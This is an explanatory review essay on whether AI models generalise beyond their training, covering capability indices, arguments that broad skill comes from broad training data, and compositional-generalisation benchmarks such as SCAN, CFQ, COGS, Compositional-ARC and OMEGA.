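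In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch published an extension of the index that estimates four abilities for each test-taker and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Based on the benchmarks that weigh most on each ability, the researchers named them fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question answering (older, mostly saturated tests). The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but on fluid intelligence they were probably between average people and experts.

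The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability version. Part of this gain may come from including people, whose results fit the single scale badly, so it may not reflect only differences between models. The axes are also uncertain, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis.

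The ECI is still a reasonable way to compare models with each other. But a high score does not show that a model is better than people in general, because that depends on the kind of task.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Zhu examined it for four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that require tools. If these benchmarks measure something that others miss, they deserve their own column on a leaderboard. Zhu checked this in two ways and got opposite answers.

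In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own once the release-date trend was removed. Standard checks found only one factor across all 12 benchmarks, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

The predictive test withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, which Zhu summarised either as one general factor or as three factors. With linear methods, which were the most accurate, using three factors instead of one reduced squared error by 0.037 of the benchmark's total variance (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to economic tasks. The gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. The predictors also included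 the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu did not run the harder test of withholding all four at once.

A company choosing a model for office work would lose a little information by looking only at a general score. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might have a maths index of 160 and a general index (ECI) of 155, which means it does as well at maths as a typical model with an ECI of 160.

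These indices and the categories behind Epoch's correlations divide capability by subject, not by kind of generalisation. A maths benchmark can contain familiar problems, longer ones and some that need a new method, and its average score combines results on all of them. A correlation of 0.68 between maths and coding scores therefore cannot show whether models that do well on new pairings also do well on longer problems.

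## The case that broad skill comes from broad training data

A model that can draft contracts, repair software and fill in spreadsheets may have one general ability behind all three skills, as in Epoch's deep world, or its developer may have trained it in each separately. Several writers favour the second explanation, arguing that models look general because developers have trained them on an enormous range of tasks, and that models gain little on tasks outside that range. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th that was new to it. Its scores on the 57 games alone might make it look like a good all-round player.

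### Training environments for sale

Much of this training is reinforcement learning in environments. An environment is a simulated workplace with a set of tasks and a program that grades the results. One example is a copy of a shopping website where the model has to return an order.

The podcaster Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, reports that one supplier, Mechanize, says an engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one failure seen in a frontier model.

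Developers also buy data that resembles the tests, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps to train open models, describes in his 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*. He writes that they will pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks "practically identical" to the test questions, though they do not train on the questions themselves. The best models typically score 0 to 5% on a hard new test when it comes out, and newer models, which may have trained on data in the same format, soon score above 20%. Lambert therefore sees popular benchmarks as training goals, and a steep rise on one of them as weak evidence of progress elsewhere. He thinks researchers solve domains because they focus on them, "not really by accident". He accepts that models sometimes generalise, but finds this hard to track.

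Patel thinks these purchases show that developers don't expect their models to learn on the job as people do any time soon. If they did, they would have little reason to train the models on each piece of office software in advance. One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

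The purchases are weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Suppose a model gets 70% of spreadsheet tasks right without special training, but customers will pay only for a model that gets 95% right. The developer would buy spreadsheet environments even though the model had generalised fairly well.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

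Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects developers also draw on benchmarks when they design training environments, perhaps without meaning to. This could explain why a model that does well on hard tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

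Sutskever accepts that evolution might account for people's advantage in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning.

Sutskever gave no measurements. His company also has an interest in the claim, because it has raised less money than its largest rivals and is relying on new research ideas to compete. He was also comparing models with people, and a model could generalise much worse than a person and still improve a good deal on tasks outside its training.

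### Reed's argument about automated AI research

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research, with each generation building a better successor. They expect systems far better than people in every field to follow soon afterwards. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, puts this about a year after coding is fully automated. Tom Reed disputes the step from automated AI research to superiority in every field, and his argument is the most detailed version of the coverage view.

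Reed starts from the premise that models, like people, get good at what they practise. His evidence is that their abilities are uneven. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. If models drew on one general ability, he would expect their performance to be more even across tasks.

Reed also argues that developers lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet has plenty of advice about running a restaurant, but few step-by-step records of anybody doing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed asks how far coding models would have got with today's talent and computing power if the internet had never existed. He guesses that making up for the missing data would have taken tens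 of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now.

Better sample efficiency, meaning the ability to learn from fewer examples, would not make up for having no relevant data. If a company has no data on which drone designs work best in combat, a model that needs a thousandth as many examples still has nothing to learn from. Reed also doubts that developers have improved sample efficiency much. He thinks better data explains most of the gains in what models achieve with a given amount of computation.

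Reed also does not think that simulations can supply the practice. A simulated restaurant needs a grader that can judge what diners like, and graders make mistakes even in coding. He cites a finding that the people who maintain the software in SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automated graders accepted. His other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so some of that information does not exist until a product is on sale.

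Reed concludes that automated researchers shut inside a data centre would mostly raise benchmark scores. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that superhuman ability in most fields would have to wait until companies had put models to work there and collected the results. He does not claim that such ability is impossible, and he allows for some shortcuts. AI companies are their own customers for code and for some legal and marketing work. They could also open factories and have the workers wear cameras, though he expects this to be slow and expensive.

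The argument depends mostly on whether "practice" in the first premise means only practice at the task itself or also practice at anything related to it. If only the task itself counts, the rest of the argument follows easily. If related practice counts too, a model trained on physics, electronics and software has some experience relevant to drone design, and better sample efficiency would let it use that experience better. People rely on related experience all the time. Someone opening their first restaurant does not know the customers but may learn quickly.

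Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks, but says he would expect AI companies to have demonstrated it by now. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence, because a convincing one would require a company to disclose what its model was trained on, and companies rarely do.

Reed also considers whether automated researchers could invent a method of continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. Such a model could be released knowing little about restaurants and learn the work on the job. He doubts that researchers could tell a good method from a bad one without testing it on varied real problems. But developers already have many environments, and could test a learning method on some they had held back. Reed gives no evidence that a method that learned quickly in those environments would learn slowly in a restaurant.

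In a comment under Lambert's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that the forecast in *AI 2027* is about AI systems that beat people at the whole job of AI research, including messy work with data and the discovery of new paradigms. Systems that good might find a better way of learning. Designers can build an ability they lack. The engineers behind the best chess programs, for example, cannot play nearly as well as the programs do. This counts against Patel's view that a system without a child's ability to learn is very unlikely to solve a problem that has occupied researchers for most of a century.

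### Skills that nobody targeted

Pretraining is the best counterexample to a strict coverage view. After pretraining, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Sutskever says more pretraining made models better at everything, more or less uniformly, without anyone having to choose which skills to include.

A supporter of the coverage view can answer that web text already contained practice at nearly everything. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining might give a model the first student's 10,000 hours of practice without targeted training. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data. GPT-3 therefore shows that a model can learn a skill its developers didn't target, but it doesn't show that the skill was missing from the data.

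The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems "spontaneously" developed strategies such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. These strategies could be useful in many subjects, though the models developed them while practising mathematics and coding puzzles. Lambert reports that when his team trained the model Tülu 3 on a small set of artificial examples of following instructions, its mathematics and reasoning improved as well. He calls this a lucky find, and controlled experiments are needed to show how often such transfer happens.

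### Learning during use

Models might not need training on every task if they could learn new ones from the prompt. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published by Second Thoughts in August 2025, the software developer Steve Newman questioned whether they can. He suggested that examples in a prompt may help a model retrieve an idea it learned in training but not learn a new one. He argued that if models learned quickly from examples, they should be able to solve ARC puzzles, but at the time they still struggled with the newer versions.

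Models have since improved greatly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the newest version with the foundation's standard harness. A model that could only recall what it saw in training would be unlikely to score this high unless OpenAI had trained it on very similar tasks, which outsiders cannot check.

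Newman also has doubts about long projects. Someone who joins a company spends weeks learning how things work there, whereas a model has only what fits in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Enlarging the window is expensive, and Newman doubts that a larger one can replace lasting memory on a large project. Patel expects developers to make progress on continual learning, but thinks reaching the human level may take another 5 to 10 years.

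### If AI systems build the training tasks

Newman also asks whether a model's enormous breadth of knowledge could make up for poor sample efficiency, and how far developers can get by putting everything in distribution. The answer depends partly on how much engineering time it takes to build training environments. At one engineer-week per environment, 1,000 environments would take one engineer about 19 years. If an AI system did most of the work and the engineer spent an hour checking each environment, the same 1,000 would take the engineer 25 working weeks.

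A contributor to *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, an online discussion, expects AI systems to affect how training environments are built, probably substantially. One method is to collect publicly available software tools and train models to use them. The contributor thinks that developers can automate most of this work and are already doing so, but does not expect a massive payoff.

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Toner asks where computers can grade answers to hard problems besides mathematics and coding, and how far gains in the graded areas spill over into others. If computers could grade almost everything, training could cover a very broad range of fields with hardly any spillover, but if they can grade only a few fields, progress everywhere else depends on it. Training also needs accurate graders. For a task like running a restaurant,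 inexpensive training environments don't help if the grader is wrong about what diners like.

Long tasks are a further obstacle. Newman points out that a model learns roughly one bit, success or failure, from each attempt at a task. Learning this way is tolerable when an attempt takes minutes, but very slow when it takes a month.

The tasks also keep changing. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this would be easy to train for. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a training process for every small part of every job. Automation might make that affordable, but shash42 notes that people respond to each new ability by giving models new kinds of problems, which exposes new gaps.

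### Telling coverage from generalisation

The coverage view can become impossible to disprove. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard says that models cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution, but that the distribution is so large, and there are so many ways to interpolate within it, that nobody knows the limits. An objection in the same discussion is that once "inside the distribution" includes every recombination of everything people have written, it is unclear what would count as outside. To make the view testable, its supporters have to name in advance the tasks they expect models to fail.

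The two explanations make different predictions about the following observations.

| Observation | If skill comes from coverage | If models generalise broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, when a developer adds environments for 100 other skills but none for travel | Hardly improves | Improves as the variety of other skills grows |
| Practice needed to reach 80% on each new skill | The 100th skill needs about as much as the first | The 100th skill needs far less |
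| Scores on a new test, for models of similar general ability finished before and after its release | The later models do much better | The two groups do about equally well |
| Play at a newly invented game, with the rules in the prompt | Improves with experience only if the game resembles familiar ones | Improves with experience even if it does not |

Only developers can make the first two observations on frontier models. They would need to keep the total amount of practice constant and vary only the number of skills, since more training of any kind might make a model more reliable with its tools. Pretraining would still complicate the results, because the web is full of text about booking travel. A gain could mean that training on other skills helped the model use what it had already read, which is a real but smaller benefit than learning to handle something new.

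Outsiders can compare models released before a test with models released after it. But test designers often pick questions that existing models get wrong, and this alone would make the older models look worse. A fair comparison needs questions that the designers chose without trying them on any model.

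## Can models recombine parts they already know?

The argument about whether neural networks can go beyond their training is older than language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who understand a sentence also understand its recombinations. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) borrows an example from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó, in which anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" will also understand "brown cat". A system of rules has this ability by design, because a rule for joining an adjective to a noun works for every adjective and every noun. A neural network learns from examples, and its design does not guarantee that it will handle "brown cat" after learning the other two phrases.

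*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) attributes to Fodor and others the stronger claim that neural networks cannot recombine parts systematically at all. A single network that did so reliably would refute this claim, but not the weaker one about guarantees, because its success might be due to the particular way it was trained. According to *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), the experiments that followed the 1988 paper were inconclusive.

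### SCAN and the missing verb

The first three benchmarks described here, SCAN, CFQ and COGS, date from 2017 to 2020. They are now mainly of historical interest because their creators tested small networks without pretraining, but later tests still use their designs.

Lake and Baroni created SCAN, a language of 20,910 commands that resembles the toy language of hops and steps. A model has to translate each command into actions, so "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump. They trained 180 recurrent network configurations five times each, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

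| Training commands | Test commands | Best network overall | Best network on this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" combined with other words | 0.08% | 1.2% |

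The random division was easy. The best network overall got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. Longer commands were much harder, partly because the networks ended their outputs too early. When the researchers forced the outputs to the correct length, the accuracy of the best network for this test rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" is the most informative result. A network that had learned the rule for "twice" should be able to apply it to either command. In training, the left-turn action also appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had examples of how it fits into longer sequences, whereas the jump action appeared only in the answer to "jump" itself.

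Lake and Baroni concede that the test with "jump" may be unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they added some combined commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the rest was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A system that had worked out the rule should not need so many examples. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes how the networks generalise as "fuzzy" and "similarity-based".

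Some errors also suggest that high scores did not come from applying rules. One network that scored about 90% on "turn left" correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in a small English-to-French translation model. They added the sentence "I am daxy" and its translation, "je suis daxiste", to the training data 1,000 times. They then tested the model on eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "tired", a word it had seen in 80 different constructions, replaced "daxy".

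### How CFQ separates parts from combinations

Lake and Baroni chose by hand what to leave out of training, and a different choice might have given a different result. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) looked for a method that covers all kinds of combination at once. They call the single parts atoms and the combinations compounds. They argue that in a good test, each atom should be about as common in the test set as in the training set, so that the model has had practice with every part, and the compounds should differ as much as possible between the two sets.

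In the simplest example, a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test questions swap the verbs, giving "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The model has therefore seen every part of the test questions in training.

Moisio and colleagues took their divergence formula, 1 − Σ pᵏ × q¹⁻ᵏ, from this method, along with the values of k (0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds). As before, p is an item's share of the training set and q is its share of the test set. A small example shows the effect of the lower k. Suppose that 90% of the "who" questions in the training set are "who directed" and 10% are "who produced", and that the test set has the opposite shares. With k = 0.1, the calculation is:

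(0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9) + (0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9) = 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847

compound divergence = 1 − 0.847 = 0.153

Now suppose that "who produced" never occurs in training, so that "who directed" has a share of 100%:

(1^0.1 × 0.1^0.9) + (0^0.1 × 0.9^0.9) = 0.126 + 0 = 0.126

compound divergence = 1 − 0.126 = 0.874

Removing the last few examples of "who produced" raises the divergence from 0.15 to 0.87. With k = 0.5, it would rise only from 0.40 to 0.68. The verbs can stay equally common in both sets if the questions that begin with "did" compensate for the removed examples.

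The method requires researchers to know every part of every example, so Keysers and colleagues generated their own dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), from 443 rules. It contains 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, and a model has to translate each one into a database query. The rules are the atoms, and the ways they combine are the compounds. A program builds the training and test sets one example at a time, each time picking the example that brings atom and compound divergence closest to their targets. With atom divergence kept at or below 0.02, the highest compound divergence the team could reach was about 0.7, according to Google's *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020).

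The researchers trained three designs on about 96,000 CFQ questions and repeated the experiment on SCAN.

| Design | CFQ, random division | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random division | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention (a recurrent network) | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer (a variant that reuses its layers) | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

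A lack of data does not explain the low scores, since accuracy on the random division stayed above 95% with a tenth of the training examples. The most common error was to leave out part of the request, such as "female" in "female Spanish film producer".

Keysers and colleagues also split the data at compound divergences between zero and the maximum, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy on CFQ. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the same relationship holds for models designed specifically for compositional generalisation.

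However, the maximum-divergence test does not fully control for query length. The training queries were on average only 73% to 84% as long as the test queries, so length may explain some of the failures. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the length ratio explained only 11% to 22% of the variation in accuracy.

### COGS and the format of the answer

Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen's *COGS* (2020) tests whether a model can work out the meaning of English sentences by having it translate each one into a logical formula. Some test sentences put a familiar word into a familiar structure in which the word did not appear during training. Others use a new structure. For example, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as the object of a sentence, and the test uses them as the subject.

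Kim and Linzen tested a transformer and two recurrent networks, and all three did worse on new structures than on new words in old structures. They concluded that better scores would require models with a stronger built-in bias towards structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) suggests that the gap exists because new words in old structures only require a model to fill in a fixed template.

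But a low COGS score may not mean that a model misunderstood the sentence. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the required formulas that greatly affect scores. In the toy language, for example, if a tester wanted every letter numbered (H1, H2, H3 and so on), "hop twice thrice twice" would become harder because the model never had to write H12 in training, even though the command's meaning would be the same. Almost no model of the time made any progress on some COGS tests, and *ReCOGS* warns against reading this as proof that the models could not handle basic matters of meaning.

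### Training a network to recombine

In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a more positive result, using a method called meta-learning for compositionality. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each training problem, or episode, has its own small invented language. The model gets a few worked examples, such as "dax" for a green circle, "dax fep" for three green circles and "zup" for a red circle. It then has to translate "zup fep", which means three red circles. In the next episode the words have different meanings.

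The model must work out what the parts mean from the examples and recombine them to succeed consistently, because the meanings keep changing and memorising them doesn't help. After training on 100,000 such languages, a small transformer could interpret new instructions in new languages about as systematically as people do.

This counts against the claim that neural networks cannot recombine parts systematically, but it does not refute the weaker claim from 1988, because Lake and Baroni had to design the training to produce this ability.

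Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to coloured grids like those in Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each episode has three hidden rules. For example, objects of a certain shape rotate, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects next to a certain marker grow to the left. The model gets 12 worked examples, six with one rule applied and six with two applied together. It must then predict the result when all three apply at once.

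The researchers trained a model with 5.7 million parameters on 82,908 episodes and tested it on 8,546 others. The test episodes used sets of three transformations that never occurred together in training. For comparison, the researchers ran an easier version in which the worked examples showed all three transformations acting together, so the model didn't need to combine them itself.

| Model | Examples show all three rules together | Examples show one or two rules |
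|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on ARC puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same model, after extra training on the worked examples in the test | not tested | 78.2% |
| Small model trained by meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The small model averaged 86.7% over four different divisions of the data and scored 88.1% on a version with more varied transformations, so its result does not depend on a lucky choice of test.

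The easier version shows that o3-mini could read the grids and often infer a rule from them. Its fall from 64.0% to 0.5% is therefore at least partly due to difficulty combining the rules. In over 30% of its errors, it applied one of the rules and ignored the other two.

However, the comparison favours the small model. It was trained on tens of thousands of episodes in the same format, all with three rules in the final question. The general models had only the prompt, which never showed more than two rules at once, so they faced a larger number of rules as well as a new combination. The order of the rules can also matter, since rotating an object and then extending it to the left may give a different shape from extending it first. The examples with two rules are the main clue to the order. When the researchers removed them, the small model's average fell to 21.0%.

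These scores are also weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The strongest general model in the table, o3-mini, came out in January 2025, and the researchers ran it at low effort to save money. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, so current models may no longer score near zero on Compositional-ARC, although ARC-AGI-3 does not isolate recombination. The data and code for Compositional-ARC are public, so anyone can run newer models on it. New episodes would make a more reliable test than the published ones, which may now be in training data.

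### Language models that know the parts

Other tests suggest that language models' performance depends heavily on how a problem is posed. In a 2023 study reviewed by Mondorf and colleagues, Drozdov and colleagues prompted a language model to break each question into parts and solve them in sequence. The model came close to the best results of the time on both CFQ and COGS. The review also covers a study by Zhao and colleagues, who added contradictions to ordinary maths problems or removed needed conditions. Models did well on the original problems and on separate questions about the flaws, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they had to notice a flaw while solving the problem.

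Schmidt and colleagues tested recombination by having models turn questions into queries for DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. For example, a model might train on "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?". These contain everything it needs for a third question: who is both married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama? Each query gets an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the query returns wrong answers or misses right ones.

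The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The training questions contain up to 75% of the links in the full question at the easy level, up to 50% at the medium level and up to 25% at the hard level. A link is a single relation, such as "spouse of". A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did best on the standard version of the test. It scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on the training questions, but only 0.45 on the easy test, 0.26 on the medium one and 0.09 on the hard one.

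Schmidt and colleagues then put all the necessary parts, with their queries, in the prompt. The best scores rose to 0.57, 0.55 and 0.51. This suggests that finding the right parts was the larger problem on the hard level, but models still failed on a large share of the questions when given the parts. The test questions are longer than the training questions, so the scores reflect the difficulty of both new combinations and greater length. The researchers tested models such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, which were not the strongest available, and none that reason at length before answering.

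### New sequences that do the same thing

Some high scores may overstate a model's ability to recombine parts it knows. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) points out that two different sequences of operations can have the same effect, which it calls composition equivalence. For example, one sequence might keep only the vowels in a word, find the most common letter and sort the result, while another finds the most common letter, sorts the result and then keeps only the vowels. Both turn "banana" into "a". A model trained on one sequence can get the other right on words like this without recombining anything.

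SCAN contains pairs like this, since "walk twice" and "walk and walk" produce the same actions. These pairs may have made the random division easier, but they cannot have helped with the missing verb, because the training data contained no combined commands with "jump".

To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two to six operations and tested them on unseen sequences of the same length. They used two sets of operations. One was six random letter substitutions, which almost never form equivalent sequences. The other was common text operations such as sorting and filtering, which often do. Some models gave only the final answer, and others also wrote out the result of each operation.

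With the letter substitutions, the models that gave only final answers scored 0% at every length. Adding an operation that does nothing raised their accuracy to nearly 100%. A sequence such as "A, B, nothing" has the same effect as "A, nothing, B", so the models could treat the new sequence as an old one.

For the text operations, accuracy rose with the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training, from 0.4% when none did to 10.0% when half did and 78.2% when all did.

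These figures use a very loose definition of equivalence, which counts two sequences as equivalent if they give the same output for at least 1% of inputs. Test sequences with no equivalent in the training set are therefore unlike the training sequences in almost every respect, and the score might be low only because the test was very hard. Pruthi and colleagues also tried stricter definitions, which allow test sequences to be more similar to the training sequences.

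| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no equivalents in training | Most that copying one training sequence could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of inputs | 8% | Just under 25% |
| 50% of inputs | 28% | Just under 50% |
| 75% of inputs | 68% | Just under 75% |
| 95% of inputs | 84% | Just under 95% |

The last column follows from the definition, since a 50% threshold means that no test sequence can agree with any training sequence on half or more of the inputs. In each row, the models did no better than they might have by carrying out the most similar training sequence, so even the 84% is not evidence that they combined the operations.

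The models that wrote out every intermediate result did much better. They were nearly perfect on new sequences of familiar length, including those made of letter substitutions, where equivalence could not help them. Writing out the steps turns a new sequence into a series of familiar operations, each applied to a new string. Having to answer without intermediate steps may be one reason the gCOG networks did so badly on new combinations that included a condition. With the text operations, though, some models gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results, and a tester who marks only the final answer would miss these shortcuts.

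### Familiar operations in unfamiliar places

Even with written steps, the models did worse when operations appeared in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues use the term module coverage for how well the training data cover the positions and neighbours that each operation has in the test. They measure the difference in positions as follows:

position shift = average over positions of Σ q × ln(q ÷ p)

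Here p is the share of training sequences that have a given operation at a given position, and q is the same share for the test sequences. Suppose there are only two operations, and sorting comes first in 90% of the training sequences but only 10% of the test sequences. For the first position, the sum is 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.76. It would be 0 if the training and test shares were the same. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, whether or not the models wrote out their steps.

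Pruthi and colleagues apply a similar measure to pairs of neighbouring operations. This affects how to interpret CFQ, because a division with maximum compound divergence deliberately gives the model unfamiliar pairs. Keysers and colleagues treat failure on such a division as a failure to generalise, whereas Pruthi and colleagues treat unfamiliar pairs as a separate influence on scores, which testers should vary and report. On the letter substitutions, models coped well with changes in how common each pair was, and accuracy fell mainly when the pairs in the test were missing from training. Two tests of new combinations can therefore give very different scores because one leaves more pairs out of training.

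### The LiveCodeBench case study

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in a larger model and a real benchmark. In one LiveCodeBench task, a model reads a program and an input and predicts the output. The benchmark often has several programs that solve the same problem in different ways. The researchers chose nine problems with six programs each and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on three datasets of equal size. One dataset included four of the six programs for all nine problems, another included four for five of the problems, and the third included none.

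Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when the model had trained on other solutions to the same problem, but barely improved otherwise. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced function names with random strings, so the model was not just linking a name to a likely answer. Accuracy did improve on a few problems without such solutions, possibly because the training data still contained similar programs under other names.

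The case study is less conclusive than the experiments with small transformers. Programs for the same problem sometimes used quite different libraries and structures, and the researchers could not control the programs' length or order of operations. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that testers should call a combination new only if its overall effect is new to the model, not merely because the sequence is missing from the training data. This standard is hard to apply to commercial models. Popular programming problems have many published solutions, and Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one close duplicate in Olmo 3's open data for every exercise in one set. Random letter substitutions avoid most of this difficulty because a tester can generate them after a model is trained, and a random sequence of them is unlikely to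 match anything the model has seen.

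## Can models solve harder problems, or problems that need a new method?

A problem can be new because it combines familiar steps in a new way, because it is a larger instance of a familiar kind, or because the familiar method does not work on it. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests all three in one mathematics benchmark. These categories (compositional, exploratory and transformative, respectively) come from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

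### How OMEGA makes its problems

OMEGA has 40 templates, each a type of problem with gaps. A program fills in the gaps and calculates the answer. In one template, the task is to find the rank of a matrix; in another, it is to count the paths across a grid with some cells blocked. Each template has its own measure of complexity, such as the size of the matrix or grid, which the program can raise one level at a time. The problems require about as much knowledge as the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students.

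Each template has one main solution method, so researchers who train a model on it know roughly which method they are teaching. They can then choose test problems that are new in a particular way.

| Kind of generalisation | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
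| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961 (329); separately, find the roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 (x² + 1) |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's (130) | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 each of a, b and c (3ⁿ − 3) |

In the last row, a model can solve the training problem by going through cases. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one. That doesn't work on the test problem, because the number of cases grows with n. An easier method is to count all 3ⁿ strings of n letters and subtract the three that use only one letter.

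OMEGA also uses the rectangle problem as a compositional test. The model trains on rotated polygons and on counting patterns in words, and has to combine the two skills to count the rectangles. The same problem can therefore test different kinds of generalisation, depending on the training data.

### Frontier models on harder problems

Sun and colleagues first tested four leading models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) without training them further, using 100 problems at each level of complexity. Accuracy started near 100% and fell towards zero as complexity rose. In a blog post also called *OMEGA*, Dziri (2025) writes that two or three extra reasoning steps could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to almost zero.

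Small, independent errors would not cause such a steep fall. A model that solves 80% of five-step problems, with the same chance of error at each step, would solve about 70% of eight-step problems. But one more level of complexity may add far more than one step of work, because the number of cases to check often multiplies.

The team could read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used o4-mini to classify it. In about 38% of the wrong responses at the lowest level, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the right answer and then changed it. On the matrix problems it got wrong, calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning at level 1 to under 40% at level 7, while guesses about the answer took up a larger share. Its calculations were more accurate at the higher levels, so arithmetic errors cannot explain the whole decline in performance.

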